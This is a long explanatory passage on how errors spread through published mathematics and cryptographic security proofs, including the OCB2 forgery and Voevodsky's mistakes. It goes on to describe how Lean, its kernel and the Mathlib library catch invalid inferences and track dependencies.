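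Inoue and Minematsu's attack of 2018 takes only a few lines. Write ⊕ for adding two blocks bit by bit without carrying, so that x ⊕ x = 0. The masks are multiples of a secret block L, which depends on a number sent with the message, and 6L is the same as 4L ⊕ 2L. Let ℓ be a fixed public block that records the length of a full block. OCB2 encrypts a message of two blocks, M₁ and M₂, as

C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁)

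C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ ℓ)

and adds a tag. It encrypts a message of a single block, M, as

C = M ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ), with the tag E(6L ⊕ M).

The attacker persuades the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is ℓ, so that C₁ is 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ). The attacker then sends the receiver the single block C₁ ⊕ ℓ with the same message number. The receiver decrypts it to 2L ⊕ ℓ, for which the correct tag is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ ℓ), which equals E(4L ⊕ ℓ). By the formula for C₂, this is C₂ ⊕ M₂, which the attacker can compute because it knows both blocks. The receiver accepts the forgery every time, although the attacker never learns the key.

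The formulas also show where the proof failed. OCB2 applies the mask 2L on both sides of E in the two-block message, but only on the inside in the one-block message. Rogaway's general theorem about masks requires that no mask be used in both ways. He overlooked that an attacker could violate this condition by using messages of different lengths. Within weeks, other cryptographers extended the attack to also recover the contents of messages. The attack does not work on the versions before and after OCB2, which handle the last block differently.

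In 2007, David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer published a security proof for XCB, a scheme for encrypting disks one sector at a time. An encrypted sector was supposed to look random even to an attacker who could have other sectors encrypted and decrypted at will. Bernstein lists two teams that independently found the proof wrong, on 29 September and 3 October 2024. Their attacks recover the contents of a sector after a handful of encryption and decryption requests. Few real attackers can get a disk to decrypt sectors of their choice, but the proof was meant to cover that situation.

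Stein's lemma was proved again without changing its statement, so the work that depended on it remains valid. The security claims for OCB2 and XCB can't be repaired with a new proof, because attacks show that they are false. Anyone who uses either scheme has to change or replace it.

### Three papers withdrawn in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, with results from an internal AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. OpenAI attributed the withdrawals to a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used, so it had spread to those two papers before any of the three were released.

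About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three did, according to Xena. A kernel would have rejected the faulty argument if someone had formalized that part of the paper. Correction is also much easier when one organisation has produced all the affected papers and still controls the only official copies, as the quick withdrawal shows. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith had to search decades of journal papers by many authors.

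### Does use correct errors?

Some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that the literature corrects the errors that matter. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made this case in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which argued against machine-checked proofs about software. In their view, people come to trust a theorem because colleagues discuss it, generalise it, find other proofs and use it in their own work, and an important theorem goes through this many times. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians are poor at checking every formal detail but good at sensing weak points in an argument. He thought mathematics was reliable mainly because people think hard about its ideas.

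An article can draw on a flawed paper and still be correct if it uses only the correct parts. David Mumford's email *False theorems in print?* (1994) gives an example. Mumford had asked Barry Mazur for false theorems on which others had built, and forwarded the reply to a mailing list about computer-checked mathematics. Mazur wrote that errors often occur in the turgid parts of a paper, which people tend not to read or use. He and Joe Harris had come across a paper by Morin claiming that every smooth cubic fourfold (a four-dimensional shape defined by an equation of degree three) is rational, which means roughly that four freely chosen numbers can label almost all of its points. They saw immediately that the paper had to be wrong, and one of Harris's students found the error. Gino Fano had quoted Morin's paper often in a later article, but only the correct part, and as far as Mazur and Harris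 could tell, Fano's article was entirely correct.

The history of Stein's lemma partly supports this view. Researchers exposed the error by reusing the method, and the lemma mattered enough for several groups to look for new proofs. But by then 12 years had passed, and other papers had already relied on the lemma. Bernstein's list also includes Daniel Litt's January 2025 account of how an attempt to prove a conjecture ran into one wrong recent paper after another. Those errors also came to light through use, but they hindered the people trying to build on the papers.

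Mathematicians can use a wrong theorem for decades without noticing the error. Later authors cited Baker's theorem and also adapted his argument to new problems, copying the flaw, which Duval spotted only after 46 years. Mathematicians also used Roos's theorem for about 40 years. They had little chance of noticing the error because the theorem gives the right answer in the categories most of them worked with. Using a theorem tests it only in the cases where people apply it. The encryption scheme OCB2 is an extreme example. It worked perfectly for every honest sender and receiver, and only someone trying to break it would have sent the messages that exposed the flaw.

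Mazur's letter is one mathematician's recollection, and Fano may simply have been lucky or careful. Mumford gave a much less reassuring example on the same day. One participant in the discussion had said he had never met a false theorem that others were built on, with disastrous results. Another suggested that people forget such cases, but Mazur doubted this because he thought mathematicians would remember the collapse of a whole theory. In *Errors in Mathematics*, Mumford (1994) replied with the example of the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which studied the shapes that polynomial equations define and produced deep results for about 50 years.

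Mumford describes a gradual decline in standards over the careers of three leading members of the Italian school of algebraic geometry. Guido Castelnuovo was completely rigorous. Federigo Enriques, as far as Mumford knew, never published anything false, but he admitted that some of his proofs left out special cases, and some of these later turned out to be central. Francesco Severi began with brilliant and correct discoveries, but in the 1930s and 1940s he published books "full of garbage". Mathematicians elsewhere did not notice at first, but they then grew sceptical and could no longer tell which of the school's results had been proved.

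Other mathematicians did eventually correct the errors, as the optimistic view predicts. But members of the school had used one another's results throughout without stopping the decline. In Mumford's account, it took Oscar Zariski and André Weil to clean up the subject in the 1940s and 1950s. When he wrote in 1994, mathematicians were still occasionally searching the school's work for correct results.

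## Why did Voevodsky turn to machine-checked proof?

Vladimir Voevodsky (1966–2017) won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. He later gave up the field that had made him famous and worked on getting computers to check proofs. In his essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), adapted from a lecture, he explained the change by describing several errors, two of them his own.

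### The lemma in the seminar paper

Voevodsky won the Fields Medal for his work on motivic cohomology and the Milnor conjecture (Grayson, 2018, *The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky*). A cohomology theory attaches algebraic objects to a shape to record features such as its holes. Motivic cohomology is meant to do this for shapes defined by polynomial equations. When Voevodsky began working on it around 1990, mathematicians had conjectured that such a theory existed, but the field lacked firm foundations.

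One groundbreaking attempt was Spencer Bloch's 1986 paper "Algebraic Cycles and Higher K-theory". Soon after publication, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1. Voevodsky calls the lemma a moving lemma in the slides for his 2014 lecture *Univalent Foundations*. Moving lemmas let mathematicians replace an awkwardly placed shape with an equivalent one that crosses other shapes cleanly, much as turning one of two coinciding lines makes them meet at a single point.

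Nobody could fix Bloch's proof, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. A new proof, made public only in 1993, replaced one paragraph of the original with 30 pages of complex argument, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it. It relied on an older result by Mark Spivakovsky, who at about the same time announced a proof of a well-known conjecture on the resolution of singularities. Mathematicians believed Spivakovsky's proof of the conjecture for several years before someone found a mistake in it.

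Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander found a way to avoid Bloch's lemma. Their approach relied instead on "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", a paper that Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky gave twenty lectures on the theory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma in the paper was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated.

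The Institute's *Publications*, a list of Voevodsky's works, identifies the faulty lemma as number 4.22 in the preprint and 4.23 in the version Princeton University Press printed in 2000. Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application. This replacement appeared in 2006 as Lemma 22.10 in a book of lecture notes, so readers who relied on the published literature had the wrong version for six years after he knew about the mistake.

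"This story got me scared," Voevodsky wrote. He thought the seminars had missed the error because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to follow, comes from an author they trust and looks like other arguments they know to be correct. The editors whom Greiffenhagen interviewed had noticed the same deference to well-known authors, and Baker's flawed step had spread partly because it resembled correct arguments.

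A human reader eventually helped expose the error, but this required one of the world's leading mathematicians to follow a whole lecture course with the author in the room. Few papers will ever get that much attention.

### A theorem its author believed for over twenty years

Voevodsky's other error was in his first published paper with Mikhail Kapranov, on ∞-groupoids. He dates the paper to 1989, but the Institute's list has a two-page announcement in 1990 and the full paper in 1991. The full paper appeared in the proceedings of conferences held in 1989 and 1990, which may explain his date.

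The paper develops an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's for describing a space. The description starts with the space's points and the paths between them, then adds the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. Paths and deformations can be reversed and joined end to end. Grothendieck proposed that the resulting structure, called an ∞-groupoid, captures everything about the space that survives stretching and bending.

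In an ordinary space, the rules for joining paths hold only up to deformation. Suppose joining two paths means covering each in half the available time. Joining path A to path B and then adding path C gives the same route as joining A to the combination of B and C, but at different speeds. One can deform either journey into the other, but they are not identical. In a strict ∞-groupoid, these rules are exact equations, which makes calculation much easier. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids could still describe every space, as long as reversing a path only had to undo it up to deformation.

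In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, which shows that strict ∞-groupoids cannot describe even the surface of a ball. The reason comes from a short calculation. Choose a point on the surface and consider the path that stays there without moving. A deformation can start from this motionless path, sweep across the surface and return to it. Two such deformations, a and b, can be combined side by side, written a · b, or one after the other, written a ∘ b. In a strict ∞-groupoid these operations obey the interchange rule:

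(a · b) ∘ (c · d) = (a ∘ c) · (b ∘ d).

Let e be the deformation that changes nothing. Inserting e in two different ways gives

a ∘ b = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = a · b

a ∘ b = (e · a) ∘ (b · e) = (e ∘ b) · (a ∘ e) = b · a

so a · b and b · a are exactly equal. In a real space one can also turn a · b into b · a, but only by sliding a and b past each other, like two coins changing places on a table. If the coins swap twice in the same direction, each travels in a full circle around the other, which is different from both staying still. On the surface of a ball, this circling motion produces a feature that no further deformation can remove. In a strict ∞-groupoid the swap is an equation rather than a motion, so the feature disappears.

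Simpson wrote that mathematicians had in principle known about this problem for some time. He added a version of the argument that covers any reasonable way of turning strict groupoids into spaces, including the unusual one that Kapranov and Voevodsky had used. But the two had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's paper.

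Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay in recognizing the error. Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the mistake in the original proof, so the error might have been in either paper. Kapranov and Voevodsky also had strong reputations by then. Other researchers doubted the theorem enough to avoid using it, but nobody openly challenged the two men.

Later papers bear out the first reason. In 2005, *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* still reported that Simpson had concluded that one of the two papers must contain an error. Some specialists accepted Simpson's result before Voevodsky did, since *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) treats it as proved. But in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), Simon Henry wrote that, as far as he knew, it was still unclear where the mistake was. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture*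 (2018), he concluded that Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated the complexity of pasting diagrams, the patterns in which many paths and deformations fit together.

Twenty-nine years after the full paper came out, Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traced the error to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. The sentence, which begins with "Therefore", says that a series of elementary changes will always turn one diagram into another. Hadzihasanovic gives an example in which no such series exists. He also gives a proof of a version of the main result from the first half of the paper, so that half was at least partly right.

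A proof assistant would have stopped at that "Therefore" and displayed an unsolved goal. Kapranov and Voevodsky would have had to construct the series of changes, and might have noticed that they couldn't. Formal proofs would also have made things easier for Simpson. If both papers had been formal proofs from the same definitions and axioms, the kernel would have accepted at most one of them, unless the system itself was inconsistent.

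### Looking for a program

Voevodsky became interested in computers before he accepted Simpson's result, so that result does not explain his interest. By his own account he started looking for a practical proof assistant around 2000, while Grayson (2017), in *An introduction to univalent foundations for mathematicians*, dates his first thoughts on the subject to 2002. At the time he was worried about the lemma in the seminar paper and about a new project that he called 2-theories.

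The "formulas" in this project were three-dimensional diagrams with numbered arrows. Writing the arguments out rigorously would have taken enormous effort and produced a text that was very hard to read. Voevodsky asked who would make sure he had not forgotten something, when mistakes in much simpler arguments took years to come to light. He largely stopped what he called "curiosity-driven research" and began to think about tools. The Institute's *Univalent Foundations: New Foundations of Mathematics* gives his estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and his view that more original ideas need more checking. Nautilus' *Visionary mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky dies at 51* quotes his broader warning that mistakes could accumulate as mathematics became larger and more complex.

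Proof assistants had existed since Automath in 1968, but Voevodsky found none that suited his kind of mathematics. He recalled that proof assistants were almost a forbidden subject among mathematicians. Conversations about them would drift to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. That theorem concerns statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove, and it doesn't prevent a computer from checking a written proof. Otherwise, people would cite one or two computer-verified versions of existing proofs as evidence that the idea was impractical. Among the few mathematicians who kept trying, Voevodsky named Thomas Hales and Carlos Simpson, whose counterexample he still rejected at the time.

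### What changes for someone checking a proof

Voevodsky decided that the main obstacle to checking proofs by computer was the foundations of mathematics. For most of the twentieth century, mathematicians took set theory, in which every object is a set, as the foundation of their subject. Hardly anyone writes ordinary proofs in the language of set theory, but people who check proofs by computer have to use some foundation every day.

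Set theory gives objects properties that mathematicians don't care about. It commonly defines the number 3 as the set {0, 1, 2}, so "2 is an element of 3" is true. *In memoriam Vladimir Voevodsky 1966–2017* points out that the same statement is false for the non-negative integers, because set theory builds the integers differently, from pairs of natural numbers. Mathematicians treat the natural numbers and the non-negative integers as the same thing and move theorems between them without comment. In set theory this is not safe for every statement, so a formal proof has to justify the move.

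Voevodsky's system, univalent foundations, is based on type theory, in which every object has a type, such as natural number or group. The type determines which statements about the object make sense. For example, "2 is an element of 3" is ungrammatical. Univalent foundations adds the univalence axiom, under which two types that correspond perfectly are equal, so any statement that holds for one holds for the other.

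When an informal proof contains the words "we identify X with Y", a reader normally has to trust that the rest of the argument doesn't depend on any difference between them. With univalence, the author gives the correspondence between X and Y, the computer checks it, and every theorem about X can then be transferred to Y. Mathematicians who use different but equivalent definitions can combine their results without going back through each proof.

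The axiom implies, strangely, that an equation can have several different proofs. For example, the type with two elements, true and false, corresponds to itself in two ways, since one can leave the elements alone or swap them. Each correspondence gives a different proof that the type equals itself. Proofs of equality behave like paths between points, and equalities between those proofs behave like deformations of paths. Voevodsky described this as a reversal of the idea he and Kapranov had worked on. They had tried to describe spaces using ∞-groupoids, whereas he now used space-like objects to encode the rest of mathematics. This also let him write directly about higher-dimensional structures like those in his work on 2-theories.

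According to Grayson, Voevodsky had settled on the details by 2010 and had spent three months writing proofs in Rocq. These proofs, collected as *Foundations*, later became part of UniMath, a larger library by several authors. The Institute's *Univalent Foundations and the Large-Scale Formalization of Mathematics* describes a special year on the subject in 2012–13 that brought together 32 researchers, and about two dozen mathematicians wrote a 600-page book in less than six months. Voevodsky now did his own mathematics with a proof assistant, and wrote that he no longer went home worrying about mistakes. His last project was to prove with complete rigour that the new foundations were sound, and he finished eight papers on it before he died.

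### How far others followed him

In 2014 Voevodsky wrote that most mathematicians still did not believe in the project. He predicted in his slides that proof assistants would eventually become the norm. Many more mathematicians use them now, but they mostly work in Lean with Mathlib rather than in univalent foundations. According to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026), Mathlib had 281,979 theorems by July 2026.

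Lean is also based on type theory, but it lacks the univalence axiom. The formal proof in *On the asymptotic Makar-Limanov rank conjecture* (2026), for example, uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One of them makes two statements equal if each implies the other, which amounts to univalence for statements alone. Adding the full univalence axiom to Lean would cause a contradiction. It would give two proofs that the true/false type equals itself, one from swapping the two elements and one from leaving them alone. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical, so true would equal false. People who use Mathlib therefore need other ways to carry results between equivalent objects, and often have to prove that a particular result carries over.

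Voevodsky's own major theorems seem to have no machine-checked proofs yet. Grayson suggested in 2017 that formalizing Voevodsky's work on motivic homotopy theory would be a fitting memorial. According to a report quoted in *AI completes the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Maryna Viazovska's theorems were the only Fields Medal-winning results of this century formalized by spring 2026. That would exclude the work that won Voevodsky his medal in 2002.

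Even neighbouring parts of the subject have been hard to formalize. In January 2026 Sophie Morel gave a talk, *Nori's construction in Lean*, about formalizing a construction that underlies a different theory of motives. On paper the construction follows from known results in a few lines, but she subtitled her talk "the many ways that a formalization project can fail".

### Hales and Scholze

Hales turned to machine checking because his referees could not finish checking his proof. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74%. Hales announced a proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It had hundreds of pages of text and depended on long computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who worked for several years and reported that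 they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

Hales had meanwhile started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 work-years. He and his collaborators completed it in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The formal proof is about 500,000 lines long and confirms the conjecture. Hales had shown that a computer could check a proof too large for referees, but few mathematicians could have put that much work into one theorem.

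In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields Medalist, challenged readers of Kevin Buzzard's blog to formalize, and so check, one of his own proofs. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, which they needed to apply their new algebraic methods to the real numbers. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof and still had "some small lingering doubts". He wrote that many groups were studying the new theory, but as far as he knew they had all stopped before reaching this proof. He also admitted that he had sometimes persuaded people with wrong arguments, including a supposed proof of a well-known conjecture that had convinced some top mathematicians.

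Voevodsky had learned from his seminar paper that an author's reputation can let a mistake go unnoticed, and Scholze took the same risk seriously before anyone had found an error. Johan Commelin led the project that followed, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which used Lean. The team had checked the part that worried Scholze most by the middle of 2021 and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. Nuccio, one of the participants, lists 18 contributors. They did not fully understand the argument when they began, but they simplified the proof and found that it needed only minor corrections.

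## How does a checked library keep a false result from spreading?

The Liquid Tensor Experiment checked one theorem that its author had doubts about. Stopping errors from spreading also requires checking each later use of a theorem, including uses by people who have never read its proof. Lean's users get this check by building on shared libraries, mainly Mathlib.

### From a written proof to a usable theorem

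Lean works through a file one definition or theorem at a time. For a theorem, the first step is elaboration, which fills in details that mathematicians leave unsaid, such as whether a symbol stands for a natural number or a real number. Elaboration also runs the tactics to produce the proof term.

The kernel then checks the term. In type theory, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. The kernel works out the type of the finished term from its parts and compares it with the statement. Lean keeps a record, called the environment, of everything defined and proved so far. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of The Lean Language Reference, the kernel checks every addition to the environment before Lean makes it. At the end of the file, Lean saves the additions in a form that other files can import. A separate program, lean4checker, can run everything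 in the saved file through the kernel again, in case a badly written tactic has bypassed the check.

A theorem in another file can now use the one about even numbers:

```
theorem even_add_three (a b c : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) (hc : IsEven c) :
    IsEven (a + b + c) :=
  even_add_even (a + b) c (even_add_even a b ha hb) hc
```

The theorem is that the sum of three even numbers is even, and the last line is the whole proof, written directly as a term. `even_add_even` works like a function. It takes two numbers and a proof that each is even, and returns a proof that their sum is even. The part in brackets gives a proof that a + b is even. Combining this with `hc` gives a proof that a + b + c is even, which is the theorem.

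Without the assumption that c is even, the author would have no `hc` to put in the last place, and the proof would fail. Journals do not require authors to prove that the conditions of a theorem they cite are met. In a formal version of his security proof for OCB2, Rogaway would have had to prove that the scheme met the condition of his theorem about masks, which he could not have done. Similarly, anyone applying the corrected version of Roos's theorem in Lean would have to prove that their category has a set of generators.

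When the kernel checks `even_add_three`, it uses the statement of `even_add_even` but not its proof. A newcomer asked about this on the Lean community's forum in *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it?* (2024), and the developer Kyle Miller replied that only the statement matters. Authors who cite a result from a journal paper also use only its statement, but no kernel has checked its proof.

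### Tracing a theorem's assumptions

The newcomer had noticed that a theorem compiled without errors even though it used a lemma whose only proof was `sorry`. Similarly, `even_add_three` would still compile if someone replaced the proof of `even_add_even` with `sorry`, and Lean would warn only about `even_add_even`. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that the editor's double tick, the usual sign of a finished proof, can appear next to a theorem that depends on an unfinished one.

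The command `#print axioms even_add_three` would list `sorryAx`, which shows that the theorem depends on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean checks every theorem that a proof relies on, directly or indirectly, so it finds a missing proof at any depth. Kevin Buzzard told a newcomer that `sorry` is "viral" because it affects every theorem that depends on it.

If the list includes an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones, someone has usually added an assumption, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption. Authors can record the list they expect and have Lean compare it with the actual one at every build. The Lean manual recommends this for noticing when an update to someone else's library brings in a new axiom.

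Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith had to search by hand for the results that relied on Baker's claim, because Lean's `#print axioms` command can't be run on a journal article. If those results had been in Lean, with the claim assumed as an axiom, the command would have listed it for every theorem that depended on it. Someone would still have had to find out which of those theorems were true.

### Rebuilding after a change

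Suppose someone on a shared project adds the false lemma that k(k + 1) is always a multiple of 4, with `sorry` as a placeholder for the proof. Two colleagues then use the lemma in their own files, and both files compile. One derives the true result that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 8, and the other derives the false result that k(k + 1)/2 is always even.

Then somebody notices that 1 × 2 is not a multiple of 4 and weakens the lemma to say that k(k + 1) is even. When Lean rebuilds the files that import the lemma, both proofs fail because each relies on k(k + 1) being a multiple of 4. The error messages look alike, so the colleagues still have to work out which theorem is true. But both find out about the problem at the next build, whereas Brent took four decades to learn of Erdős's repaired proof.

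Some changes do not require a rebuild. In November 2025 Mathlib adopted a system that separates what each file makes public from what it keeps private. Proofs are always private, so changing one will not cause other files to be rebuilt, according to *The Module System* in The Lean Language Reference. Morrison (2025) announced the change in *Mathlib has moved to the new module system* and showed that someone could edit a proof in the middle of Mathlib without Lean rechecking the files that depend on it. This is safe because those files use only the theorem's statement, which has not changed, and the kernel still has to accept the new proof.

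Changing a public statement triggers a rebuild. So does adding a public theorem, because it can affect how tactics behave in later files. Definitions differ from proofs because a later argument may depend on a definition's exact form, and most of Mathlib's definitions are still fully visible to other files.

Computers are fast enough to recheck the whole library routinely. Ullrich (2026) reports in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* that building Mathlib's more than 9,000 files takes nine and a half minutes on a server, using the equivalent of about 23 processor cores.

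As Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Growing Mathlib*, a program merges an approved change into Mathlib only if the main version of the library will still pass all its tests. Someone who weakens a lemma therefore has to repair every Mathlib proof that this breaks before the change can be merged. When contributors merely rename a theorem, they keep the old name working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one.

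Projects outside Mathlib do not automatically get this protection. Each project builds on a particular version of the library, and its maintainers see what a change has broken only when they move to a newer version. If they never update, they may never find out.

### Tao's missing case

In October 2023 Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist who was then learning Lean, formalized his paper *A Maclaurin type inequality* (Tao, 2023) and found a mistake in it. For a list of n real numbers, Tao writes sₖ for the average of all products of k of them. For the list 1, 2, 3, the average s₁ is 2, s₂ is (2 + 3 + 6)/3 = 11/3, and s₃ is 6. Tao proves that if two neighbouring averages are small, in a suitable sense, the later ones cannot be very large.

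The mistake was in a preliminary section. Tao had shown that, for n of at least 3, |sₙ|^(1/n) is at most the larger of the two values that

(2n)^(k/(2(n−k))) × |sₙ₋ₖ|^(1/(n−k))

takes for k = 1 and k = 2. He planned to apply this bound repeatedly, going down from n by one or two at a time, which meant adding up many exponents of the form k/(2(n − k)). To make the sum manageable, he replaced each exponent with a slightly larger expression,

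½ log((n−1)/(n−k−1)).

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of two logarithms, so most of the terms cancel. Going from 10 to 8 and then from 8 to 7 gives ½ log(9/7) + ½ log(7/6), which is ½ log(9/6), the same as going from 10 to 7 in one step.

The replacement is allowed because the new expression is the area under the curve 1/(2(t − 1)) from t = n − k to t = n, which is never smaller than the old exponent. The values for k = 2 show how close the two are and where the method fails.

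| n | Old exponent, k/(2(n−k)) | Replacement, ½ log((n−1)/(n−k−1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 1 | ½ log(2/0), which is infinite |

When n is 3 and k is 2, the denominator n − k − 1 is zero. The area starts at t = 1, where the curve goes to infinity. The bound on |s₃|^(1/3) is then infinite, so it is useless for the rest of the argument.

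In a post on 24 October, Tao (2023) described how he found the problem. At one point the goal in Lean was 0 < n − 3, the condition for the denominator to be positive when k is 2. The only relevant assumption was n > 2. Tao tried `linarith`, a tactic for proving simple inequalities, and it failed because n = 3 satisfies the assumption but not the goal.

Lean's conventions could not have hidden the mistake. As Tan (2026) explains in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Lean gives every division and logarithm a value, with x/0 = 0 and log 0 = 0. The last entry in the table is therefore 0 in Lean rather than infinity, so Tao's step would have required a proof that 1 ≤ 0.

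The repair uses the old exponent when n is small. For n = 3 and k = 2, this exponent is 1, so the factor (2n)¹ is 6. For any single n, a few such steps give a finite constant. The theorem requires only that one constant work for every n, so Tao could treat a few small cases separately and take the largest resulting constant. The corrected paper does this for n below 6 and uses the logarithm only when n is at least 4.

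A careful reader could easily miss the mistake. The formula is correct for every n from 4 upward, so testing a typical value such as 10 would not reveal the error. The condition n ≥ 3 was also right for the inequality just before it. The theorem is of interest for large n, so a referee has little reason to try n = 3, and Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that referees pass over steps that look plausible. An expert might even guess, correctly, that a problem with one small value would not endanger the theorem, but Lean's kernel does not accept a proof on the basis of such a guess.

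Tao took about an hour per line to formalize the repaired argument. The whole paper took about a hundred hours over a month, and he found no other errors apart from very small typos. He also obtained an explicit constant for the main theorem, 160e⁷ or about 175,000, where the original argument had shown only that some constant existed.

After finishing, Tao wrote that Lean had one great advantage over ordinary mathematical writing. If he changed an assumption at the start of a long argument, Lean quickly identified the later steps that might need changing. When he makes dozens of such small edits in prose, he often introduces new errors that are tedious to find.

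### A true theorem about the wrong object

The kernel blocks an invalid inference, one in which the conclusion does not follow from the stated premises. It does not block a definition that fails to match its name. Suppose someone mistypes the definition of an even number:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 3 * k
```

If `IsEven` is mistakenly defined to mean "is a multiple of 3", the proof of `even_add_even` still passes unchanged, because the sum of two multiples of 3 is a multiple of 3. The proof of `even_add_three` also passes, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual. Both theorems are true, but they are about multiples of 3. Every later theorem that mentions `IsEven` would have the same fault, so a wrong definition can spread through a checked library much as a false lemma spreads through journals. Somebody would notice the mistake when they tried to prove that 2 is even.

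Errors in real formal statements are harder to spot. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026), Tao describes an inequality that Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof proved very quickly. The formal statement contained n^(3/2), but Lean treated 3/2 as natural-number division, which drops the remainder, so the inequality AlphaProof proved had n¹ instead.

### What Mathlib's reviewers judge

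People are therefore responsible for the definitions. According to the Lean manual's advice on validating proofs, even a proof that passes the everyday checks is meaningful only if the developers of the imported libraries made sure that their theorems state what they were meant to state. Contributors and reviewers do this work for Mathlib.

Mathlib began in the summer of 2017, when much of Lean's core library moved into a separate project. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, at Carnegie Mellon University, led it at first. It grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in about two years, with 73 contributors, according to *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2019). Lean 4 was in practice a new language, and volunteers later spent ten months converting about a million lines to it. By October 2026, Hales reports, Mathlib had nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions, 2.5 million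 lines of code and more than 700 contributors.

A maintainer must approve every change to Mathlib, which had about 30 maintainers in 2025. Anyone can comment on a proposed change, and a group of experienced reviewers can recommend it to the maintainers. Baanen and colleagues compare these reviewers and maintainers to journal referees and editors. Automatic tests confirm that the proofs compile without `sorry` and that nobody has added an axiom or tampered with Lean's environment, so a Mathlib reviewer, unlike a referee, does not have to work out whether the proofs are correct.

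Reviewers can then concentrate on qualities other than logical coherence, which van Doorn and Ebner (2020), in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, point out is only one of the properties people want from such a library. Reviewers consider whether a result is in the right place, whether the documentation is clear, and above all whether the design will suit the people who build on it. Two definitions that are equivalent on paper can be very different to work with in Lean.

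Mathlib's treatment of distance is an example. A metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two points. A topology specifies only which sets of points count as open, and every metric determines one. Mathematicians can get a topology on the plane by combining the topologies of two lines, or by combining the distances on the lines and taking the topology that the new distance determines. On paper, the two topologies are obviously the same. If Mathlib had defined them by separate constructions, Lean could treat them as different objects, and a theorem about one might not apply to the other without extra work. Mathlib's definition of a metric space therefore includes a topology, together with a proof that it agrees with the distance. Both constructions then give the same topology by definition, so theorems about one apply directly to the other.

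Programs called linters help the reviewers by looking for suspicious patterns. One reports assumptions that a proof never uses, which often means that the theorem holds more generally. A prototype linter warns about subtraction of natural numbers, because 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean, and an author who forgets this can write a statement that means something unintended. Linters find only the patterns they are programmed to find, so they cannot replace a reader who knows the subject.

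Human review is slow. Most of the maintainers also have teaching, supervision or administrative duties, and in 2025 about 1,500 proposed changes were open at once.

### Libraries written by AI

AI systems can now write formal mathematics much faster than Mathlib's maintainers can read it. Tau Ceti, a library supported by the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, uses AI systems to write and review all its mathematics. People write roadmaps to set what the library should cover, and they instruct the AI reviewers to look for statements that don't match the intended mathematics and for vacuous ones, such as a theorem whose assumptions nothing can satisfy.

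Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib and follows its design decisions. An automatic process regularly selects a recent version of Mathlib, and AI systems repair whatever the update breaks. The new version enters Tau Ceti only after a full set of tests, a review and an audit of the axioms. Mathlib's contributors may take parts of Tau Ceti and rework them, but nobody submits its material to Mathlib in bulk.

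The project's description calls AI-formalized definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". Its developers are working on tools for auditing long chains of definitions. They also expect trust in a definition to grow as more theorems are proved about it and connect it to other parts of mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust theorems in much the same way. Proving theorems about a definition would quickly expose the faulty definition of an even number, but it would be slower to expose a definition that is wrong only in rare cases, just as use was slow to expose the error in Roos's theorem.

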